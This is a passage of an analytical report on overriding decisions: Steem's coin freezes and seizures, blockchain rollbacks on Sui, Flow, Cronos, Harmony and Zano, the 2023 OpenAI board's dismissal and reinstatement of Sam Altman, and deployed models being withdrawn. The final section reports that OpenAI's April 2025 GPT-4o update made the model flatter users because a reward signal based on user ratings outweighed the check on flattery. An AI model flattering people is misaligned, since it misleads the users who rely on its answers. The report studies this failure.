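*Fork-based user migration in Blockchain Online Social Media* (Ba, Michienzi and colleagues, 2022) used machine learning to predict who would move, and found that social and economic information both mattered, whichever method it used. *The Hub-bit* (Galdeman, Ba and colleagues, 2022) examined whether well-connected users influenced their contacts' decisions, using about 206 million social actions and 4 million financial ones. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2025) added the content of people's posts to the study of groups, and found that engagement with posts about the migration was linked to leaving.

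The division between users also weakened. Dileo and Zignani (2025), in *User Migration in Blockchain-Based Online Social Networks*, used a neural network to represent each user's position over time, based on their interactions with others. These representations became polarised around the time of the migration, then spread out again over the following months. The split therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on who ran the chains but a more temporary one on how users interacted.

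### The seizure of opponents' coins

People who moved to Hive still owned coins on Steem, and many began unlocking them to sell. The 13-week wait now delayed them, so someone who started on 20 March would not have unlocked everything until 19 June.

Steem's new producers froze eight accounts on 4 April, including Notestein's. Together the accounts held coins worth $3.2 million. In *We Need Your Help to Protect Steem* (2020), the new producers called the freeze temporary and reversible, the same words their predecessors had used in February, and offered the owners a way to appeal. Meanwhile, Steemit's website was hiding posts about Hive, and its terms of use forbade users to mention other networks.

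On 19 May the producers announced that they would go further and take coins from 65 accounts for alleged criminal activity. Their hard fork the next day took about 23.6 million coins, worth around $5 million. Sun said he was not involved. Some Korean producers had dropped out before the fork, and Hensley said that when it took effect he could identify only two of the remaining producers as real people.

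Steem's producers did not keep the coins, because someone with access to the receiving account immediately sent them to the exchange Bittrex, with a message asking it to return them to their owners. Bittrex kept them and said it was reviewing the matter. In August, *Steem Community Sues Bittrex Seeking $16 Million* (Shome, 2020) reported that Notestein, Hensley and others had sued the exchange in a federal court in Virginia.

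Fortune (2023) reported that after the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Bittrex in April 2023, the company stopped operating in the United States and its US subsidiary declared bankruptcy. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims waiting alongside its other creditors. The rescuer had kept the coins from Steem's producers but had given control of them to Bittrex, which the owners then had to fight in court.

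### Whose claim was better?

Both sides said they were defending property and decentralisation, and both used control of the software against their opponents' coins.

| | February freeze | Hive's exclusions | May seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost out | Five Steemit accounts | Steemit and some supporters of Sun's producers | 65 accounts |
| Warning | None | Three days | One day |
| Effect on existing coins | Locked for eight days | None, but no matching Hive coins | Taken |
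| Reason given | To enforce the founders' promises | To keep out people who had helped centralise Steem | Alleged criminal activity |

Sun had a reasonable complaint about the freeze. He had paid for the coins, and the producers had locked them before he used them to vote. Several users pointed out that a committee able to freeze Sun's coins could freeze anyone's, and that the producers were also protecting their own paid positions. In *An Open Letter to the Community* (2020), the Steemit team said the freeze might be illegal and accused the producers of threatening to cancel coins.

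But the same letter acknowledged that Steemit had previously used its coins for development and not for voting. The producers were therefore enforcing an arrangement that users had relied on for years, even if the buyer had never agreed to it. Their case would have been stronger if they had consulted users first, set an end date and blocked only the votes. They could then have claimed legitimacy from a fair process as well as from preserving the existing arrangement.

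Hive's treatment of Steemit's coins is easier to defend than its treatment of Sun's voters. A community that leaves because of one owner's voting power can hardly give that owner the same power on the new chain. The Korean users' votes were a small part of the problem, and the rules had allowed them. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer in the community, argued that Hive was free to give new coins to whomever it liked, which is different from taking money people already have. He was right, but the excluded users still lost out if the migration lowered the value of their Steem coins and they got no Hive coins to make up for it.

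The seizure is the hardest of the three to justify. By May, the former producers had left, and most of the people who lost coins were trying to withdraw them. Sun's supporters argued that Hive had cancelled opponents' coins first, but nobody on Hive had taken coins from a Steem account.

Steemit had promised to return control to the community after four to six weeks. On 2 April Sun said he had removed his producers and would try to stay neutral. Voting records collected by Li and colleagues show that Steemit's main account kept helping to elect Steem's producers until about August.

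## Blockchain rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

Ethereum's operators did not take back the coins stolen from Bybit in 2025, but operators of several smaller blockchains have since taken back stolen or forged coins. On Sui and Flow, they targeted particular coins, as Ethereum's had in 2016. On Cronos, Harmony and Zano, they rewound the whole ledger by between two hours and about a month. A rewind can't recover money that has already moved to another blockchain, and it also erases bystanders' transactions.

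### How many operators had to agree

Many blockchains run by validators have a two-thirds threshold like Ethereum's, so stopping something takes fewer validators than changing it. With 30 equal validators, 21 must approve a block, so any 10 can halt the chain or keep one account from spending. On a chain run by miners, a group with more than half of the computing power can both stop something and change it.

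| Network | Whose agreement mattered | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| THORChain, 2025 | 19 of 90 operators | Reopened trading |
| Sui, May 2025 | Validators with about a third of the pledged coins for a freeze, then a wider vote | Froze most of the stolen money and approved its recovery |
| Flow, December 2025 | Validators, and the businesses connected to the chain | Dropped a rewind and destroyed forged coins |
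| Cronos, August 2026 | A small group of validators, many of them under one company's control | Erased about two hours |
| Harmony, August 2026 | Validators, with help from exchanges | Discarded everything after the attack |
| Ravencoin, August 2026 | Two mining pools | Built a competing chain |

While the Bybit thieves were using THORChain to swap their ether for bitcoin, the network's operators voted on whether to reopen trading, a decision about a freeze rather than a rollback. Nineteen were in favour, 18 were against and 53 took no recorded position, so 21% of the operators decided the outcome, and one changed vote would have reversed it. Operators earn fees on swaps, so they had a financial reason to keep trading open. A longer halt would have slowed the thieves down, but it might not have saved the money, since they could have looked for other places to swap it.

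In August 2026, two mining pools held most of the computing power on Ravencoin, a blockchain based on Bitcoin's software. They built a competing chain that could reverse three days of transactions. Bitcoin's 2013 repair also depended on two pools, but those pools moved to an existing chain at the developers' request.

The time needed to replace three days of history depends on the size of the majority. If pools with a share *s* of the computing power start from a block three days old while everyone else extends the original chain, they catch up after 3 ÷ (2*s* − 1) days. That takes 15 days with 60% of the power, six with 75%, and just under four with 90%. If the pools split off at the start of the three days, they are ahead almost from the beginning. In either case, the other miners can do little except join them or persuade exchanges to reject the new chain. Anyone paid during those three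 days would be exposed to a double spend, as OKPay was in 2013.

### Sui and Flow: repairs without a rewind

On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on the Sui blockchain. The flaw, in a check on very large numbers, was loosely similar to Bitcoin's 2010 bug. Cetus shut its main trading pools within about half an hour. Sui's validators then refused to process transactions from the attacker's accounts, which froze $163 million, according to Digital Money Box's *Blockchain security firm releases Cetus hack post-mortem report*. The other $60 million was out of reach, leaving about 73% recoverable.

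Only the attacker could sign a transfer, so to recover the frozen money the validators had to adopt software that would move the coins without a signature. They voted on this, and by 29 May validators with 90.9% of the pledged coins had approved it. Cetus used its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation to cover most of the stolen money that had not been frozen, and reopened on 8 June.

Critics objected that validators who can block a thief can block anyone, as Steem's users had said of the freeze on Justin Sun's coins. Sui's procedure answered this objection better than Steem's had, because the validators froze the coins immediately but waited for a public vote before taking the more intrusive step. But the vote did not limit what validators could freeze in the future.

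The operators of the Flow blockchain announced a full rollback after an exploit in December 2025 that cost about $3.9 million. Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery* reports that they dropped the plan when bridge operators and legal advisers objected, warning that it would give some people double balances. A bridge takes coins on one blockchain and pays out the equivalent on another.

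Suppose a user sends 100 coins from Flow to Ethereum after the attack, and the operators then rewind Flow to a point before the attack. The user now has 100 coins on Ethereum and the original 100 on Flow, and the bridge is 100 short. Someone who sent 100 coins the other way loses them, because the bridge has taken the coins on Ethereum and the rewind has deleted the ones they received on Flow. Flow's operators could not correct either error by themselves, because they did not control the records on Ethereum.

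Instead, validators approved an emergency upgrade that kept legitimate transactions, restricted accounts linked to the forged coins and destroyed the coins. The chain restarted in stages, beginning with a read-only test period. Investigators traced the money that had left the chain through the swapping services THORChain and Chainflip, and asked exchanges to freeze it.

Clawditor (2026), an unsigned technical note, reports 98.7% support for the upgrade, measured by pledged coins. It describes a system account with temporary power to take forged coins from any holder and send them to be destroyed. This harmed bystanders less than a rewind would have, but it gave one account power over other people's property. Users had to trust the operators to choose the right targets and then remove that power.

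### Cronos: two hours erased

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, rolled back its ledger on 30 August 2026 after an attacker emptied Tectonic, a lending application that held nearly half the money on the chain.

Tectonic let users borrow against coins they deposited as security, which it valued at market prices. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker exploited this. The attacker deposited $5 million, borrowed Tectonic's entire supply of its own little-traded token, TONIC, and deposited that as further security. A program repeated the borrowing and depositing 98 times. The attacker then spent $1.4 million of borrowed money on TONIC, which pushed its price up almost 300 times in seven minutes. Tectonic's software valued the security at hundreds of millions of dollars as a result, so it allowed the attacker to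 borrow everything in its nine markets.

Bitquery, which indexes blockchain data, had copied the ledger up to four seconds before Cronos stopped. Its copy is valuable because the attack no longer appears on the chain. It also covers twelve days of preparation, in which the attacker rehearsed with about $1,900 of each of several coins and tested moving funds out through a bridge.

The final theft took place at 12:49 UTC. Cronos's team noticed about 36 minutes after the attack, but the chain did not stop until 14:32, more than an hour later. Money kept leaving until 83 seconds before the halt, when the last batch crossed the bridge. By Bitquery's count, $8.3 million got out in 103 minutes, or about $80,000 a minute. At a steady rate, more than $5 million of that would have left after the team noticed.

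Press accounts of the theft give very different totals, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $75 million taken | Dollar-backed coins that went to one of the attacker's wallets |
| $120.4 million taken | Everything the attacker borrowed from all nine markets |
| About $6 million escaped | Dollar-backed coins that reached one wallet on Ethereum |
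| $8.3 million escaped | Everything Bitquery traced to four wallets on Ethereum, at prices soon after the theft |
| $9.19 million escaped | Cronos's own figure |

The last two figures probably differ because they were calculated differently. Bitquery found about $111.2 million still on Cronos at the halt. Subtracting that from $120.4 million leaves about $9.1 million, close to Cronos's figure, whereas Bitquery's $8.3 million is the value of what arrived. The attacker may have lost the difference by quickly selling large amounts of less common coins. The recoverable share was 92% by Cronos's figure and 93% by Bitquery's.

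Validators restarted the chain from the last block before the attack, discarding 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour 54 minutes of history. Cronos Network (2026) announced that blocks had resumed at 23:49 UTC, just over nine hours after the halt. Molly White, whose website *Web3 is Going Just Great* catalogues failures in the industry, puts the interruption at almost 24 hours. The two figures may measure different things. Cronos told node operators to restart from a copy of the ledger made at 09:52 the next morning, so some wallets and applications probably came back long after the first new block.

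Tectonic's depositors got their balances back, and so did the attacker, who recovered the $5 million put up as collateral. The loss seems to have moved to the bridge's operators, or whoever supplied its money, because the bridge had paid out on Ethereum against coins that the rewind then returned to Tectonic. The attacker ended up with the kind of double balance that Flow's partners had feared users would get. Cronos was still settling accounts with bridges and exchanges when it published its review on 7 September, and according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), it did not explain what would happen to the missing money. By then the attacker had put about 3,259 ether through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from.

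The rewind also cancelled other traders' transactions. In the 17 minutes around the price manipulation, 236 accounts made 638 trades in one TONIC market, and only three were the attacker's. Cancelling them all helped people who had bought at the inflated price and hurt those who had sold.

White reports that some people thought the decision exposed how centralised Cronos was, since it had relatively few validators and Crypto.com controlled many of them. Others objected to stopping an entire blockchain because of a fault in somebody else's application. Cronos replied that it had weighed the finality users expect against the money at risk, and that restarting without a rewind would have left the borrowed coins with the attacker. That is a good reason to stop the chain and take back the coins, but a weaker reason to erase every other transaction, because Flow's operators had found a way to remove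 coins without doing so. A targeted repair would have been more difficult on Cronos, though, because about $60 million of the stolen money was in a shared trading pool, where the attacker owned about four fifths of the deposits and other people owned the rest.

Cronos uses a design descended from Tendermint, but its fast finality did not prevent a rollback once the validators agreed to run software that started from an older block. Daodu (2026) argues in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that Bitcoin and Ethereum are protected from deliberate rewinds because coordinating thousands of independent operators is practically impossible, not because of mathematics. Daodu is right that mathematics does not prevent a rewind, but overstates how many people have to be involved, at least on Bitcoin, where large pools can move much of the computing power at once.

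### Harmony: why a selective repair looked unsafe

A flaw in Harmony's own chain made a repair easier to justify than on Cronos. Harmony divides its work between parallel chains called shards. When a user moved coins from one shard to another, the receiving shard relied on a record of the transfer. The flaw let an attacker submit the same record repeatedly and receive new coins each time without anyone giving any up. The security company Verichains notes that an upgrade on 13 July was meant to prevent such repeats. A month later, the attacker used the flaw to create about 3.01 trillion of Harmony's ONE coins, roughly 200 times the existing supply.

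| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August, 23:25 | Last known state before the attack |
| 12 August, about 01:00 | ONE's price begins to fall on the exchange OKX |
| 01:42 | An outside analyst, Juiceberg, reports about 4 billion forged coins |
| 04:26 | Harmony confirms the attack and asks exchanges for freezes |
| 05:25 | Harmony publishes four accounts for exchanges to block |
| 06:30 | Developers finish merging the repair |
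| 06:39 | Harmony pauses its bridge |
| 17 August | Harmony publishes its rollback plan |

Harmony's public count of the total supply did not include the forged coins, so anyone relying on it would have missed the attack. Juiceberg found the coins by looking at the blocks directly. By then, about 2.8 billion of the first 4 billion had reached exchange accounts. Later, the attacker moved another 2.4 trillion in under two minutes, too fast for any committee to respond.

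The size of the loss is unclear. The forged coins were nominally worth about $3.6 billion at the price before the attack, but nobody could have sold them for that, since all genuine ONE coins were worth only about $11 million in total on 17 August. An early estimate of $3.2 million seems to cover only the first wave. The recoverable share is unknown because exchanges did not disclose how much they froze and Verichains found no verified figure for what the attacker earned.

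Harmony considered destroying the forged coins, blocking the attacker's accounts, moving everyone to a new coin, and keeping the honest transactions while removing the rest. The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026) explains why the milder options were difficult. Harmony had traced nearly all the forged coins, but many had passed through trading pools and bridges and mixed with other people's money, so destroying those would have hurt innocent users.

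Replaying only the honest transactions can change their results, because those results depended on what the attacker had done. Suppose a trading pool holds 1 million ONE and $1,000, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. The attacker sells it 1 million forged ONE, which leaves it with 2 million ONE and $500. An innocent user then spends $100 and receives about 333,000 ONE. In a replay without the attacker's sale, the same $100 buys only about 91,000 ONE. If the user has since paid 200,000 ONE to somebody else, that payment now fails, and so do any later payments that relied on it.

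Someone would have had to decide how to handle each of these failures, and the chain could have split unless every validator applied the decisions identically. Harmony concluded that a single cut-off was "the fairest and most secure" option because it treated everyone alike and carried the lowest risk of another attack or a disagreement between validators. It said an independent security company had agreed. It also cited earlier decisions on Bitcoin, Ethereum and BNB Chain, and Nasdaq's cancellation of mistaken share trades.

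The cut-off meant discarding 109,126 ordinary transactions and 315 that concerned validators' deposits. *Harmony Proposes Rollback To Resolve Hack That Forged Trillions of Tokens* (Castro, 2026) reports Harmony's finding that 96% of the affected transactions were automated, most of them by trading bots, which leaves roughly 4,400 that people probably made themselves. The 96% figure may understate the damage because it counts transactions rather than money, and one of those 4,400 could have involved somebody's savings.

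The team prepared replacement blocks to build on the earlier state, because simply restoring an old copy of the validators' databases could have left behind some data from the discarded period. That data might have reopened the attack or left validators with different versions of the chain. The team also rewound both active shards to the same moment, although the forgery had affected only one, because the shards exchange coins and have to stay synchronized.

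Holders complained that the plan did not mention coins they had pledged through exchanges, and one called the investment their biggest mistake in cryptocurrency. Crowdfund Insider's *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit* linked the plan to wider worries about whether such ledgers are permanent or decentralised. In its answer about equal treatment, Harmony addressed the choice between remedies but not who should have made it.

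Verichains dates the rollback to 17 and 18 August, although the plan Harmony published on the 17th set no date and made the change depend on validators, exchanges and technical checks. The repair worked, but on 6 September Harmony announced that it would close the network and give holders matching coins on Ethereum (Harrison, 2026, *Harmony shuts down over AI fears*). Users with coins in smart contracts had three days to withdraw them, because the move did not cover those balances.

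Harmony closed mainly for reasons other than the rollback. Its applications held more than $1 billion in early 2022, before thieves took $100 million from its bridge, and about $150,000 by September 2026. The team also wanted to start an AI video business. Because so little was left on the chain, operators could discard several days of activity without upsetting many people, and few people had much to lose when it closed.

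### Zano: a month of history

Zano's rollback in September 2026 covered about a month, nearly 400 times as long as the period Cronos erased. The length matters because people treat old payments as settled. An exchange may still be able to reverse a customer's withdrawal after two hours, but after a month the customer may have spent the money, and a shop that accepted coins will have delivered the goods. A month-long rollback takes coins back from everyone who received them during that time, unless the payers send them again.

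Zano is also designed to hide who pays whom and how much. Outsiders therefore cannot easily trace particular coins, which makes it harder for operators to do what Flow's did and remove only the bad ones. Privacy can also delay detection, which lengthens the period operators would have to rewind.

### Whether AI helped to find the flaws

Harmony said it was closing because of the threat from "state actors and AI agents". But neither Harrison nor Verichains attributes the discovery of Harmony's flaw to an AI system, and an attacker could have found it by reading the public code. Harrison reports a suspicion that better AI models explain the rise in attacks during 2026. Castro cites figures from the analysis company TRM Labs, which counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of the year, compared with 83 a year earlier. The increase is consistent with that suspicion, since recent models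 are good at finding errors in code, but the count does not show how attackers found any particular flaw.

The attack on Cronos used a known method. In 2022 a trader took more than $100 million from another lending application, Mango Markets, by inflating the price of a little-traded token and borrowing against it. Bitquery thinks someone was controlling the Cronos attack by hand, because after one transaction failed, the attacker adjusted it and tried again. An AI agent could have done that too, so the retry is weak evidence either way.

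## OpenAI, November 2023: a board decision reversed by staff and investors

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back, after 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI's staff and investors had undone a decision by the people whose job was to restrain the company, whereas the blockchain repairs of 2010 to 2026 mostly undid thefts or software errors.

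### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers, so it set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit.

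OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested through a related subsidiary, whose operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a law school blog post.

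Altman described the board's power over him as a protection for the public. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023 (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). But Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified in court that the board could supervise the company only if the company's leaders kept it informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

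### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, neither worked there nor held shares in the company.

Sutskever had told the three outsiders that he was worried about Altman's conduct, and they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

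On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, testified that he had known nothing in advance. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

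Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. Murati wanted him back too, despite her complaints about him. When the talks failed on Sunday, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited at first, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Toner disputed his recollection that the other directors supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. OpenAI had already written in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

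On Monday morning Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signatories wrote that they might move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The other three directors still refused the demands. Shear, whom they had chosen as chief executive, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

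The board gave way on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, at first, their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, in a message published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor).

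### Why the threat to leave together worked

OpenAI's staff had other jobs open to them. Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune (2023)). Microsoft was the better destination because it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it. Employees could have resumed much of their work there, just as the people who left Steem could copy its ledger.

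They could also watch the number of signatures grow. Tech Monitor reported 505 from a staff it put at 700. Later counts passed 700 out of 770, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747, or 97% of staff, at the end of Monday. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every name belonged to an employee, but the board could have had little doubt that most did.

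An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing, since the board could replace a few dozen people but not 700. Once most of the staff had signed the letter, anyone who held back also had to consider what it would be like to stay at a company that had lost nearly everyone else. Signing was also easy, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and didn't have to give up anything unless the board forced them to follow through, which it never did.

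For the same reasons, the 97% overstates how many people supported Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court she had signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Similarly, the mining pool Ethpool supported Ethereum's 2016 fork against its members' vote because it expected everyone else to support it. Sutskever still thought the memo was accurate when he changed sides, or at least he never withdrew it. At the trial, he explained his reversal by saying he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

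Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and no buyer would pay that for a company whose staff had left. Employees with shares therefore did best if Altman returned and OpenAI survived, and Microsoft's offer protected them if he did not. Their financial interests favored the same outcome as their loyalty to Altman, but this doesn't prove that they signed for the money. Sutskever, for one, testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

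The investors had agreed that the mission came before their returns, and Microsoft had no vote on the board, but Microsoft was still free to hire OpenAI's staff. The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but its value lay largely in employees who could resign and computers that Microsoft owned.

The board could still have refused to reverse its decision and let the company collapse. When executives told the board that a collapse would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied with words to the effect that it would be consistent. Sutskever remembered her putting it more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at the time.

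Toner's answer follows from OpenAI's founding documents, which put the mission ahead of the company's survival. But a collapse would not have stopped the work. Most of the staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and had made no promise to put OpenAI's mission first. If the board had held out, it might have ended its own oversight of the technology without stopping its development.

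### An overridden safeguard or a corrected mistake

Critics of Altman's return argue that the people the board was meant to restrain overpowered it. Altman had said the board could fire him, and the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the directors seemed to have lost their seats for trying to do their job. The letter quoted Toner as saying that the decision to fire Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively.

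The former directors' testimony supports this account of their motives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that they told the court they had acted on a pattern of behaviour by Altman "related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley described repeated crises and said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

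Altman's defenders see the dismissal as a hasty, badly explained decision that staff and investors quickly put right. Their best evidence is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

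The review is limited as a judgment of who was right. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, chose the law firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI published only a summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Whether Altman's conduct required his removal is also a high bar, since a board may have good reasons to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss. And the finding about product safety doesn't refute the critics' main argument, which is that a board that can't believe its chief executive can't check what he says about safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

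The criticism of the process is harder to answer, because Sutskever largely agreed with it. He testified that the process was "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had believed Murati's accounts without checking them with the other people involved, including a claim about whether the new model GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the company's safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati, the source of much of the material, told the court that her concern had been Altman "creating chaos", not safety (Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). She had wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to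 deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Both accounts can be partly true, since the directors had serious grounds for distrust and also handled the dismissal badly. It is unclear whether a better explanation would have saved their decision. Murati, Nadella and Shear all pressed for reasons and did not get satisfactory ones, so the board may have lost allies it could have kept. But Microsoft's offer and the employees' shares would have been just as valuable if the board had published the whole memo. The directors also kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would block it, so they could not prepare the staff or Microsoft and had almost no support when the news broke.

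No court has settled the argument. Most of the testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### What became of the board's powers

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors who had led large companies or foundations. Campbell testified that she had worried that Toner and McCauley's replacements did not have the same experience with safety. During 2024 OpenAI closed both of its teams for long-term AI safety, and Sutskever and Campbell left. Those decisions may have had causes other than the reversal of the board's decision, and Campbell described a longer shift from research to products.

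On 28 October 2025, OpenAI restructured the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement, and the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, compares it with the old one.

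| | In November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full management control of the company | Appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time |
| Directors' duty | Mission before investors in all decisions | Mission alone in safety and security decisions, with other interests allowed elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus more shares if the price rises enough |
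| Nonprofit's control of AGI once it exists | Yes | No |

The nonprofit can therefore still force out a chief executive by replacing the company's directors if they refuse to dismiss him or her. But the two boards have almost the same members, including Altman, so the nonprofit would mostly be overruling its own members. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

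The nonprofit's safety committee has the narrower power to require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. That is encouraging, but these were much easier tests than the one in 2023, because staff and investors lose much less from a delayed release than from the removal of a chief executive they support. The new rules don't stop employees from threatening to leave again, and Microsoft now owns about 27% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit.

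The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have one director besides Kolter who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named one. That month Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

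## Withdrawing a deployed AI model: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman because the company could not run without staff who wanted him back. A model that a company runs on its own computers looks easier to remove, though users can also resist its removal. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, users protested and got it back within days. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for every customer in under five hours, and the public could not use Fable again until 1 July.

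### April 2025: an update that flattered users

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI adjusted its personality from time to time, partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, though each had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

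Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score and user ratings for 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If each counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.5.

OpenAI's tests gave little warning. The model did well on standard benchmarks, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to catching flattery, because a flattering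 model is likely to do well.

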